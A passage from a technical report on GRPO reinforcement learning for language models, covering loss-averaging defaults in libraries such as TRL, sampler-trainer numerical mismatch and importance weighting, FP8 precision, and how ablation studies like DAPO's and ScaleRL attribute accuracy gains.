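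Liu and colleagues guess that the habit comes from pretraining. Pretraining software packs text into sequences of a fixed length, say 4,096 tokens, and averages the loss over each sequence. Dividing by the same number every time helps numerical stability and doesn't change the tokens' relative weights. When the same code is applied to sampled responses, it divides by the length of each response, which varies. Nobody has confirmed this history, and the five projects may have borrowed code from one another rather than making the mistake independently.

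The error is easy to overlook because the code for the three averaging rules is nearly the same. A typical implementation stores token losses in a table with one row per response and calls a function to average them. Sequence-mean averaging averages each row and then averages the results, token-mean averaging averages over the whole table at once, and the constant-denominator rule divides the summed losses by a fixed number instead of the token count.

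### How TRL's defaults changed

The table tracks one library, TRL, over time by comparing Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation page from about spring 2025, the page for version 0.22.1 (out by September 2025), and the page from June 2026.

| Default | About spring 2025 | By September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Sequence-mean | Token-mean | Token-mean |
| Weight of KL term ($\beta$) | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
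| Clip limits | 0.2 on both sides | 0.2 on both sides | 0.2 on both sides |
| Standard deviation | Group | Group | Group |
| Dynamic sampling | No | No | No |
| Maximum response length in tokens | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.9, top 50 tokens | Temperature 1, all tokens | Temperature 1, all tokens |
| Correction for engine mismatch | None | None | On |

The first column is close to *DeepSeekMath*. By September 2025, the same trainer's default settings gave every token equal weight and included no KL term. In the four-response group from earlier sections, equal token weighting raises the wrong answers' share of the weight from 50% to 80%.

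Hugging Face justifies the new $\beta$ by citing Open-Reasoner-Zero, *DAPO* and the Dr. GRPO paper. None of the three isolates the effect of dropping the term, so they are weak support for a default. The spring 2025 page included a warning that a $\beta$ of zero "may be numerically unstable for long training runs", but the warning was gone by version 0.22.1.

By default, TRL takes one optimisation step per batch of responses, so every probability ratio equals one and the clip limits in the table have no effect. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for an early version left clipping out of the loss for this reason.

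TRL's default limit of 256 tokens per response matters much more than the averaging rule. DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero 32,768 tokens, 128 times as many. As of June 2026, TRL's introductory example trains a small Qwen model on mathematics problems without changing the limit, and TRL keeps truncated responses in the loss by default. Anyone who builds on that example is training the model to finish within 256 tokens, whichever averaging rule they use.

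### What the option names mean

By late April 2025, the development version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* described several loss types, and by June 2026 the GRPO trainer offered eight, including CISPO and LUSPO, which earlier sections treated as separate methods. Readers can therefore infer little about the loss from a paper that reports using TRL's GRPO trainer unless it also gives the version and the loss type.

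TRL calls its default loss "dapo", but takes only the loss averaging from DAPO by default. The upper clip limit stays at 0.2 unless the user raises it to DAPO's 0.28, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* from September 2025 lists dynamic sampling as unsupported. Swift supports dynamic sampling, and its page on *DAPO* recommends turning it on with at most three rounds of resampling. The original DAPO procedure resamples until the batch is full.

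Even the averaging differs from *DAPO*'s printed formula, which divides by the number of tokens in each group. Swift divides by the number of tokens in the whole accumulated batch. TRL's page gives the same formula as *DAPO*, but according to its description of the setting, the code averages as Swift does.

Another of TRL's options, "bnpo", counts only the tokens in the local batch. It becomes sequence-mean averaging when each device processes one response at a time, and token-mean averaging over the group when all four example responses are on one device. People usually choose the number of responses per device to fit memory, but with "bnpo" that choice also changes the objective. According to Swift's page on DAPO, either "bnpo" or "dapo" can be used as the loss to reproduce the method.

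Combining options can also turn one published method into another. To reproduce GSPO, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* tells users to compute one ratio per response and to set the loss type to "grpo". Suppose a user makes the first change and forgets the second. Every token in response $i$ then contributes the same clipped term, and the default loss adds it up $|o_i|$ times:

$$\frac{\sum_i |o_i|\,\min\left(s_i\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i)\,\hat A_i\right)}{\sum_i |o_i|}$$

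This matches LUSPO except for the denominator, which is the same for every response in the batch. In Meituan's experiments, models trained with LUSPO produced much longer responses than models trained with GSPO.

### Other libraries

In June 2026, EasyDeL's *grpo config* had the same default loss name, clip limit and group standard deviation setting as TRL's, but its default $\beta$ was 0.04 rather than 0. Moving a script from one library to the other without setting $\beta$ would therefore add or remove the KL term.

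nano-verl, whose documentation links to verl's code discussions, turns the KL loss off by default and notes beside the setting that it should be on for GRPO. Once on, its weight is 0.001, a fortieth of EasyDeL's. So a nano-verl user who follows the instructions and one who trusts the defaults run different objectives, and both can reasonably call theirs GRPO.

The penalty's gradient also depends on the library. nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page describes a variant that reports the usual $k_3$ estimate but takes its gradient from $k_2$, which avoids the swapped divergence discussed in the previous section. TRL offers DeepSeek's correction for the same problem but leaves it off by default. Readers can't identify these differences from a paper that reports only the value of $\beta$.

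All of these defaults keep some form of the 2024 method. TRL's current defaults take their averaging from *DAPO* but keep the group standard deviation that Liu and colleagues object to. Hugging Face offers the batch standard deviation as an option, citing *Tricks or Traps?* for the claim that it makes reward scaling more robust. No paper in this report tested TRL's default combination as a method of its own.

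### Why two programs disagree about one token

A sampling program such as vLLM is built to generate as many tokens per second as possible, while the training program that computes gradients is built for numerical stability. Both load the same parameters and would assign the same probabilities if arithmetic were exact. But computers round, so the probabilities depend on the order of operations and can differ between the two programs.

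BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258. Real programs usually keep running sums at higher precision, but they round the values they store between layers. Two programs that split up the work differently round different intermediate results.

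Rounding the final logits has the most direct effect. For logits near 20, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.125 apart, so rounding can shift a logit by 0.06 and change an unlikely token's probability by about 6%. FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps eleven significant bits and reduces the largest error to 0.8%, but its range is much smaller, so very small gradients can round to zero unless the trainer scales them up. Another remedy is to store the last layer in 32 bits, which Hugging Face notes MiniMax did in the sampling program for MiniMax-M1. TRL has an option for doing this in the trainer.

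For the policy gradient, the consequence is that the average runs over the wrong distribution. The trainer wants an average over its own policy $\pi_{\text{train}}$ but gets responses from $\pi_{\text{sample}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_{\text{sample}}}\left[\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{train}}(o\mid q)\right]\neq\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_{\text{train}}}\left[\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{train}}(o\mid q)\right]$$

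Nothing here is specific to GRPO. Plain Reinforce has the same bias when it uses two programs, and so does PPO.

The same $\varepsilon$ can clip different tokens in two codebases, because the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer affects PPO's clipping only if the code takes the old probability from the sampler. Suppose vLLM gave a token a probability of 0.40, the training program gave it 0.50 with the same parameters, and later updates have raised that to 0.55. If the trainer recomputes the old probability, as TRL does, the ratio is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 and the token keeps its gradient. If it uses the sampler's probability, as DeepSeek did for V3.2's filter, the ratio is 0.55/0.40 = 1.375, which is above DAPO's upper limit of 1.28.

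### Measuring the disagreement

NVIDIA's *Run High-Throughput Reinforcement Learning Training with End-to-End FP8 Precision* gives a simple measure, the average factor by which the two programs disagree over $n$ sampled tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(\left|\log p_i^{\text{train}}-\log p_i^{\text{sample}}\right|\right)$$

Identical probabilities give 1. NVIDIA usually accepts values below 1.03 to 1.05 when it applies no correction.

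An average like this can hide rare but severe errors. If the programs agree exactly on 999 of every 1,000 tokens and disagree tenfold on the other one, the measure is 1.009, well inside the limit. But a 1,000-token response would typically contain one such token, and the probability of the whole response would be off by a factor of ten. Logging the largest disagreement along with the average would catch these errors.

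### Importance weights

The standard correction multiplies each sample by the ratio of the probability it should have had to the one it did have:

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})},\qquad W=\prod_t w_t$$

The token with probabilities 0.50 and 0.40 gets a weight of 1.25, which corrects for the sampler producing it too rarely. Weighting whole responses by $W$ removes the bias completely, because multiplying $\pi_{\text{sample}}(o\mid q)$ by $W$ gives $\pi_{\text{train}}(o\mid q)$. But $W$ is a product of thousands of factors and can become enormous. Weighting each token by its own $w_t$ is far less noisy, but it leaves some bias because it doesn't correct for the sampler having also produced the preceding text.

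Both versions need a limit on extreme weights, and Hugging Face describes two ways to impose one. Truncated importance sampling lowers any weight above the limit to the limit, so with a limit of 3, a weight of 5 becomes 3. Masked importance sampling sets any weight above the limit to zero, which removes the sample from the update. The original truncated method had only an upper limit, and TRL adds an optional lower one.

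TRL's June 2026 page is inconsistent about which method TRL uses. In the text, truncation is on by default and the token-level version is labeled as the default, but the configuration listing shows masking of whole responses, with an upper limit of 3 and no lower limit. If the listing is right, the correction depends strongly on response length. For example, if the log-probabilities of each token differed by independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, NVIDIA's measure would be about 1.016, which counts as good agreement. The table shows how the same noise affects $W$.

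| Response length in tokens | Median weight | Responses discarded | Average weight after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.4% | 0.99 |
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 5% | 0.78 |
| 8,000 | 0.20 | 7% | 0.39 |

Without a limit, the average weight would be 1 at every length. The mask discards few responses, but those have the largest weights, so an 8,000-token response counts on average 39% as much as it should. A library that stopped dividing by length to avoid a length bias would introduce another, which affects right and wrong answers alike. Real disagreement between programs is less uniform than in this example, since they barely differ on tokens that the model is nearly certain of. Still, a token-level correction looks safer than this default for long reasoning runs.

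### What happens at lower precision

Sampling in FP8, an 8-bit format, is faster and increases the disagreement, so it is a useful test. NVIDIA trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on a mathematics dataset for 4,000 steps at three combinations of precision.

| Sampling | Training | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 61.6% |
| FP8 | BF16 | 58.6% |
| FP8 | FP8 | 61.3% |

Using FP8 for sampling alone lowered accuracy by three points. Using it for training as well recovered nearly all of that loss, even though it made the training arithmetic less precise. The mismatch between the two programs was also smaller when both used FP8 than when only the sampler did. This suggests that the loss came much more from the two programs rounding differently than from rounding itself. NVIDIA reports one figure per setting, so some of the difference could be variation between runs.

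Importance weights closed the gap to BF16 when both programs used FP8 and narrowed it when only the sampler did. This is plausible because a weight can correct for how often the sampler chose a token but also adds noise, which grows with the mismatch between the two programs.

In another experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, NVIDIA sampled in FP8 and trained in BF16. It also moved attention to FP8, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. The disagreement between sampling and training rose slightly, but with token-level truncated weights the accuracy matched BF16, and sampling was about 48% faster. The method recalibrates its FP8 scales after every training step because the parameters change.

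*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), cited earlier as *What Broke & Why*, is less optimistic and has a chapter titled "FP8 KV Is Unsafe for RL". Verma worked with one or a few processors and a different set-up, so both positions can be right. Whether an FP8 cache is safe probably depends on the recalibration and the importance weights. NVIDIA's software recalibrates automatically when a user selects one, but a team that uses other software has to check that both are in place.

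### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router scores the experts, which are separate blocks of parameters, and sends each token to the highest-scoring ones. BF16 values between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.002 apart, so if two experts score 0.3001 and 0.3005, rounding may cause the sampling and training programs to rank them differently. The token then passes through different parameters in each program, and the two programs can compute very different probabilities for it even though neither made a large error.

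Verma reports that this happened when AWQ, a method for compressing a model's weights, changed which experts the model used during sampling. If a run's outputs change after someone speeds up the sampler, the book recommends checking for changes in expert choice and measuring the divergence from BF16 sampling. However, NVIDIA found similar accuracy curves for FP8 and BF16 on Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, so low precision doesn't always harm these models. NVIDIA's result does not show how often the router's choices differed.

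### Which instabilities were numerical

The three-point drop in NVIDIA's FP8 experiment is the clearest case of a numerical cause, because all three runs used GRPO and differed only in precision. Hugging Face also cites several reports that the mismatch destabilised training. A team that saw such a run fail could easily have blamed the loss function if it hadn't compared the two programs' probabilities.

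Some of the benefit attributed to the KL term may come from offsetting the mismatch between the sampling and training programs. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty stabilised training on responses from an older policy, and the mismatch also makes training off-policy. In September 2025, TRL users who sampled with vLLM had neither a KL term nor a correction for the mismatch by default. To test whether the penalty had been compensating for numerical errors, one could repeat a run that collapses at $\beta=0$, adding importance weights but leaving the penalty off.

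Other problems would remain even if the arithmetic were exact. The length bias and zero-variance groups both follow from the formula, and Park and colleagues showed that clipping changes entropy on its own.

The cause of collapse in mixture-of-experts models under GRPO is harder to identify. The Qwen team blames the token-level ratio, which jumps when an update sends a token to different experts, but a mismatch between the sampling and training programs could produce the same jumps. The source of the old probabilities helps to separate the two explanations. If the trainer recomputes them, the sampler's errors never enter the ratio, so GSPO's averaging can't remove them. If GSPO still improved training in such a codebase, that would suggest the cause is routing changes between updates. A more direct test would run GRPO with sampling and training programs whose probabilities match bit for bit.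 According to Hugging Face, vLLM had demonstrated such a match by November 2025, though it ran substantially slower.

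## How much of the accuracy gain each choice explains

Averaging, filtering, clipping, the KL term and the software can each change a training run, but that doesn't show how much each one contributes to accuracy. Researchers faced the same problem with PPO four years before GRPO was introduced, and their work shows what kind of experiment can measure each contribution.

### The precedent in PPO

Schulman and colleagues developed PPO as a simpler successor to Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), replacing TRPO's direct limit on the KL divergence between successive policies with clipping of probability ratios. PPO earned higher rewards, and most researchers credited the clipping. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the standard PPO code also contained nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or left out. These additions,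 which the TRPO code used for comparison lacked, include rescaling the rewards, initialising the network's weights in a particular way and lowering the learning rate during training.

To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the additions, the team trained all four combinations on three simulated robots that learn to move. Each number is the mean reward of at least 80 trained agents.

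| | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between plain TRPO and PPO with its additions, and on the walker PPO scores 501 points higher. The share of that lead due to the algorithm depends on the order of the changes. Switching from TRPO to PPO first lowers the score by 56 points, and the additions then raise it by 557. Making the additions first raises the score by 259 points, and the switch then raises it by another 242. Averaged over the two orders, the algorithm accounts for 93 points and the additions for 408. By the same calculation, the additions account for most of the lead on the hopper and more than all of it on the humanoid, where TRPO with the additions scores highest.

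The comparison slightly favours TRPO with additions, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best set of additions for it and added a new one, while PPO kept the standard set. They also tested PPO without clipping, again searching over the additions. It scored slightly higher than standard PPO on the humanoid, 6% lower on the hopper and 13% lower on the walker. They conclude that high performance doesn't require clipping, though the walker result suggests that clipping still helps somewhat.

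The additions also changed how the algorithm worked. The KL divergence between successive humanoid policies grew as training went on without the additions, but with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Clipping is meant to control how far each update moves the policy, so the additions affected the property that was supposed to explain PPO's success.

Twelve averages, each over 80 agents, require at least 960 training runs. That many runs is feasible for networks with two layers of 64 units but not for language models, so the evidence on GRPO comes from far fewer runs.

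### DAPO's table

*DAPO* gives the best-known breakdown of GRPO's accuracy. It starts from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, adds one technique at a time, and measures accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + masking of truncated responses | 36 | 6 |
| + clip-higher | 38 | 2 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 | 3 |
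| + token-mean averaging | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero method on the same base model | 47 | |

Of the 20-point accuracy gain, nine points came with the two ways of handling overlong responses and eight came with dynamic sampling. The other three came with clip-higher and token-mean averaging, the subjects of much of the later theory.

Each gain is measured only against the recipe above it. The table contains six of the 32 possible combinations of the five techniques. The team could have added the techniques in any of 120 orders, and each might divide the 20 points differently, as the two orders did for the walker.

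The order probably mattered because several of the techniques address the same problem. Token-mean averaging increases the penalty on very long wrong answers. By the time the team added it, masking was already removing truncated responses from the loss, and the length penalty was discouraging responses close to the limit. If the team had added token-mean averaging first, it might have raised accuracy by more than one point and left less for masking to improve.

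Dynamic sampling was added last, so its eight-point gain was measured in a run that already used four other techniques. Its effect depends on them, because clip-higher keeps responses varied and so leaves fewer zero-variance groups to replace. The gain might be larger or smaller in plain GRPO.

*DAPO* reports no repeat training runs, so the gains of one or two points could be chance. Averaging over 32 attempts reduces the random variation from sampling one trained model's answers, but not the variation between training runs. *DAPO* also warns that the effects of minor changes in data or settings can grow during training, and that results often differ from expectations based on careful analysis.

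The table also doesn't show what caused the three-point lead over DeepSeek. DAPO uses its own set of 17,000 training problems, rewritten so that every answer is an integer, as AIME answers are, because a rule can check integers reliably. The lead could come from this data as easily as from the five techniques.

The table leaves out the effect of dropping the KL term, but *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) reports it for a different method, in which the model tries several reasoning patterns on each problem. Dropping the term raised average accuracy by 2.4 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 1.9 points on a 7-billion-parameter one. These gains are about as large as the one *DAPO* reports for clip-higher.

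### One technique at a time

Another approach is to test each technique separately against a common baseline. In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, using both base and aligned versions, the latter already trained by Qwen to follow instructions and reason. Their baseline was PPO's clipped loss without a value model or a KL term. They trained on easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 problems each and tested on six mathematics benchmarks.

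How well a technique worked often depended on the starting model. Token-mean averaging helped the 8B base model learn faster and reach a higher peak, but sequence-mean averaging usually worked better for the aligned version. Clip-higher slowed the fall in entropy and raised accuracy in aligned models, but in base models it barely changed entropy and sometimes lowered accuracy. Aligned models gained only about 2% from reinforcement learning in the baseline runs, which makes differences between techniques hard to detect in those models.

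The best upper clip limit also varied between models. Accuracy for the aligned 4B model kept improving as the limit rose to 0.32, the highest value tried, while the 8B model did best at 0.28. *Tricks or Traps?* suggests the smaller model may follow a "scaling law", but a few settings on one model are too little evidence for that.

Masking truncated responses helped when the maximum length was 8,000 tokens, but helped much less at 20,000. At the higher limit, most truncated responses were repetitive or failed to stop, so masking rarely prevented sound reasoning from being penalized just for being cut off.

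DAPO's table does not fit these findings. The DAPO team used a base model and a limit of 20,480 tokens, conditions in which *Tricks or Traps?* found little benefit from clip-higher or masking. But DAPO's accuracy rose six points when masking was added and two when clip-higher was added. The DAPO model was at least four times as large as those in *Tricks or Traps?*, which may account for some of the disagreement.

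For clip-higher, the number of gradient steps may matter more. The batch sizes in *Tricks or Traps?* imply one gradient step per rollout, compared with 16 for DAPO. With so few updates, the clip limits rarely take effect, and the paper reports a clipping rate of only about 0.003 for its base models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what clip-higher does when clipping is common.

Leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation helped on easy problems and made little difference on hard ones. On easy problems, most responses to a prompt earned the same reward, so the standard deviation was very small and dividing by it produced large, unstable updates. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch worked best.

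The team thinks the batch standard deviation helps because it makes gradients smaller. If so, a lower learning rate might have helped too, but the listed configuration fixes the rate at one millionth. In one PPO experiment, Engstrom and colleagues trained all 16 combinations of four additions and searched for the best learning rate for each. This prevents a technique from looking better only because it suits a learning rate chosen for a different setup.

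### A two-technique recipe

Based on these results, *Tricks or Traps?* proposes Lite PPO, a recipe for base models that adds only two techniques to the baseline. The first subtracts the group mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, and the second is token-mean averaging. Lite PPO reached higher accuracy than GRPO and DAPO on the 4B and 8B base models. On the 4B model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed, while Lite PPO kept improving.

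This is good evidence that a small base model doesn't need all of DAPO's techniques, but weaker evidence that these two are the best choice, because the team selected them for working well on the same models, training data and benchmarks that it then used to test the combination. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because *Tricks or Traps?* presents the results as curves without a table of scores and its listed configuration has a single random seed.

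Lite PPO is also close to Dr. GRPO, because dividing by the batch standard deviation only rescales each update. The comparison leaves out Dr. GRPO, so it can't show whether dividing by the batch standard deviation is better than not dividing.

### Speed and ceiling

A technique that is ahead after 500 steps may fall behind in a longer run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore compare fitted curves instead of scores at one point. Their study used more than 400,000 hours of computation on NVIDIA GB200 processors. For each run they fit the pass rate $R_C$, the average share of correct answers, as a function of the compute $C$ spent so far:

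$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate before training, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute grows. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A technique can raise the ceiling, help the run approach it with less compute, or both.

The distinction can change which setting looks better. With 768 responses per batch, the fitted values were $A=0.610$, $B=1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$ GPU-hours. With 2,048 responses, they were 0.645, 1.70 and 10,909. If both runs start from a pass rate of 30%, the formula gives:

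| GPU-hours | 768 responses | 2,048 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 52% | 35% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

The larger batch overtakes the smaller one only after almost 40,000 GPU-hours. A team that stopped at 4,000 would find the smaller batch far ahead and choose it.

Khatri and colleagues tested most design choices twice. They first added them to a baseline that resembles GRPO with clip-higher and no KL term, usually training for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings of three identical ScaleRL runs varied by up to 0.015, so the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

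| Choice | Effect on the baseline | Effect of undoing it in ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Ceiling within the margin |
| CISPO instead of DAPO's clipped loss | Much higher ceiling | Ceiling within the margin, $B$ falls from 2.01 to 1.77 |
| Leaving out zero-variance groups | Higher ceiling | Ceiling within the margin |
| Token-mean averaging within each group instead of sequence-mean | Higher ceiling | Ceiling within the margin |
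| Batch instead of group standard deviation | About the same | Ceiling within the margin |
| Sending each policy update to the samplers at once | Similar ceiling, faster learning | Ceiling within the margin |

The 32-bit last layer raises the accuracy ceiling by nine points in one test and makes no clear difference in the other. Both results can be correct, because the layer works by reducing the mismatch between the sampling and training programs, and that mismatch probably does less harm in ScaleRL. ScaleRL uses CISPO, which keeps every token's gradient even when the token's ratio is distorted. Removing the 32-bit layer did hurt results when ScaleRL was used to train Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model.

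The choices therefore appear to be partial substitutes. Removing any one of those in the table from ScaleRL doesn't clearly lower its accuracy ceiling, but removing all of them might. The team's version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe, which uses almost none of them, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more and more responses hit the length limit.

The ceilings in the baseline tests are less reliable than those from ScaleRL. The team measured accuracy every 100 steps and excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so a 4,000-hour run provides about 17 measurements to estimate three parameters. The margin of 0.02 also comes from long, stable ScaleRL runs, and short runs of a less stable recipe probably vary more.

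This may explain why the paper's conclusions don't fully agree. Its abstract lists averaging, normalisation, the selection of training problems and the asynchronous scheme among details that mainly affect speed. But in the baseline tests, some of these led to a higher ceiling, and an appendix lists the asynchronous scheme among the few choices that raise the ceiling. The longer ScaleRL runs support the abstract.

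### What did raise the ceiling

The clearest increases came from using more compute per step. Besides the larger batch, raising the response limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens increased the accuracy ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, and moving from the 8B model to Llama-4 Scout increased it to 0.710. None of these choices alters GRPO's formula. With the batch size fixed, varying the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 made little difference.

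One setting in the loss, DAPO's upper clip limit, did affect the ceiling. Raising it first increased the ceiling and then lowered it, so a badly chosen limit can lower accuracy in a way that further training won't fix. CISPO gave about the same results with an upper limit of 4, 5 or 8. Khatri and colleagues prefer CISPO partly for this reason, but say that a carefully tuned DAPO loss can reach a similar ceiling.

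More entropy didn't reliably mean better results. The runs with 768 and 2,048 responses per batch had almost the same entropy at each step, but the larger-batch run did much better on AIME.

The study didn't test dynamic sampling, the technique with the largest gain in DAPO's table. Refilling a batch could leave some processors idle in the study's software, so the team's version of DAPO instead sampled 1,280 responses and discarded the zero-variance groups. This still left more than the 768 responses in a ScaleRL batch. Khatri and colleagues regard this as similar to dynamic sampling. If they are right, much of DAPO's eight-point gain came from more useful responses in each update, and plain GRPO could obtain that part of the gain by sampling more prompts.

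The team first fine-tuned its 8B model on worked examples of reasoning, so these results may not hold for a base model like DAPO's. It also measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection. This measure suits curve fitting, but a higher ceiling on familiar kinds of problem may not carry over to new ones. However, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising with compute in the longest runs.

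### Models that use tools

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines which GRPO settings work for models that call external tools while solving a problem. It compares three recipes on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

| Recipe | Averaging | Clip-higher | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-T | Token-mean | No | No |
| GRPO-TCR | Token-mean | Yes | Yes |
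| GRPO-SCR | Sequence-level | Yes | Yes |

They conclude that clip-higher and the length penalty make training more efficient, and that cautious clipping and a KL penalty restrict exploration too much. Comparing the recipes doesn't separate these effects. GRPO-T and GRPO-TCR differ in both clip-higher and the length penalty, so either could explain a difference between them. GRPO-SCR differs from GRPO-TCR in averaging, and in the printed formulas it also replaces the token ratio with GSPO's ratio for the whole response.

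In the same paper, Yu and colleagues report a much larger effect from data. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned each model separately on two sets of tool-use examples. The first set contained existing solutions with some steps replaced by tool calls, and the second contained complete attempts by a model that really used the tools. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 4.4% after training on the first set and 33.2% after the second. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 6.8% and 17.9%.

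The 29-point difference for the smaller model exceeds the total gain in DAPO's table. However, the comparison doesn't include the models' scores before fine-tuning, so it can't separate the benefit of the real examples from the harm of the edited ones.

The choice of training problems also determined whether reinforcement learning worked at all. With GRPO-TCR, the 7B model's average reward stayed near zero on the full set of 30,000 problems. When the team selected problems to match the model's ability and trained again with the same algorithm and settings, both reward and accuracy rose.

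### Which experiment supports which claim

A paper that reports an accuracy gain from GRPO may be claiming that reinforcement learning helped, that GRPO beat another algorithm, or that one component caused the gain, and each claim needs a different comparison.

A team can show that reinforcement learning helped by testing the same model in the same way before and after training. The DAPO model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from near zero to 50%, far more than chance could explain. But proving that a model learned from the correctness of its answers requires a second run with an uninformative reward, because the random-reward experiments showed that accuracy can rise without such learning.

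A team can show that GRPO is better than another algorithm only if it gives both the same data, compute and additions, and tunes both equally well. Tuning alone can decide the result. When Khatri and colleagues used GSPO with clip limits on the scale its developers had published, it worked poorly on their 8B model. With limits about ten times as wide, it did much better than DAPO's loss in the baseline test.

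The choice of algorithm can matter little when the reward is held fixed. *Genesis* (2026), a study of reasoning about images, compares GRPO with another algorithm, SAPO, on a 4-billion-parameter model, using the same reward for both. Neither scores higher on every benchmark. In a separate experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, with the data, optimiser and compute held fixed, changing the reward from checking answers to grading responses against a list of criteria improved scores on every benchmark, by up to 2.2 points.

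A team needs an ablation to show that a component caused a gain. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an ablation as isolating one component while holding everything else fixed, and distinguishes it from a sensitivity analysis, which varies the value of a setting. The two are best run together, because a component can show no benefit in an ablation merely because its setting was poor, as DAPO's clip limit shows. Testing a component in both a plain baseline and a finished recipe also shows whether its benefit depends on the other components.

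The gain must also be large compared with the variation between runs. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) adds to GRPO a reward for agreement among responses and trains each version with three random seeds. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rises from 51.6% to 53.4%. The standard deviation across seeds is about two points for both versions, so the result is uncertain even though the design is sound.

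Testing all 32 combinations of DAPO's techniques with three seeds each would take 96 runs. A team could test whether masking and token-mean averaging solve the same problem in 12 runs, by training with neither, with each alone and with both, at three seeds each. If the gain from using both is clearly less than the sum of their separate gains, the two techniques overlap, and the one-point gain listed for token-mean averaging in DAPO's table understates what it can add alone.

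## Base models, prompt templates and evaluation noise

A reported gain may have explanations that involve neither GRPO nor its settings. The base model may already have reasoned the same way before training, or a bad prompt may have lowered its starting score. The benchmark may be too small to measure the difference, or the model may have seen the benchmark's questions during pretraining.

### Self-reflection before any reinforcement learning

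The best-known claim about R1-Zero is that it learned to stop and question its own steps, which is often called the "aha moment". Liu and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, could already do this. They gave it 500 MATH questions, searched its responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and had GPT-4o-mini judge each response. They compared the two methods because both make mistakes. A keyword search, for example, can count "check again" as self-reflection when the model is only trying the next number. The base model already produced a fair amount of self-reflection, including one response in which it broke off a calculation with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

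R1-Zero reflected more often, though not necessarily with better results. To test whether reflection was linked to accuracy, the team took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Because the comparison is within each question, this result can't be explained by hard questions prompting more reflection. But a model may also reflect because a particular attempt is going badly, in which case reflection could help and still show no advantage.

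*DAPO* reports the opposite pattern, in which its model hardly ever checked or reconsidered earlier steps early in training but began to do so later. Its evidence is two responses. In one, the model calculates that 54.75 residents of a town own all four items in a problem, notices that the number must be whole, and tries another method. These examples show that the trained model can reflect, but not how often it did so before training.

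In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label responses throughout training for four reasoning behaviours: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and enumerating cases. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of responses to about 50%. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed strong reasoning behaviours from the start and changed little.

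DAPO also started from Qwen2.5-32B, so the two teams disagree about the same base model. DAPO allowed much longer responses, which could explain why reflection increased later in its run, but not why the teams describe the starting point differently. That difference probably comes from the prompts or from what each team counted, since a model can set many subgoals without rechecking a step. Running the same detector on both teams' early checkpoints would settle the question.

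### One recipe on ten base models

Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models with GRPO and the same hyperparameters, using about 8,000 school and competition problems for each. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for six of the models.

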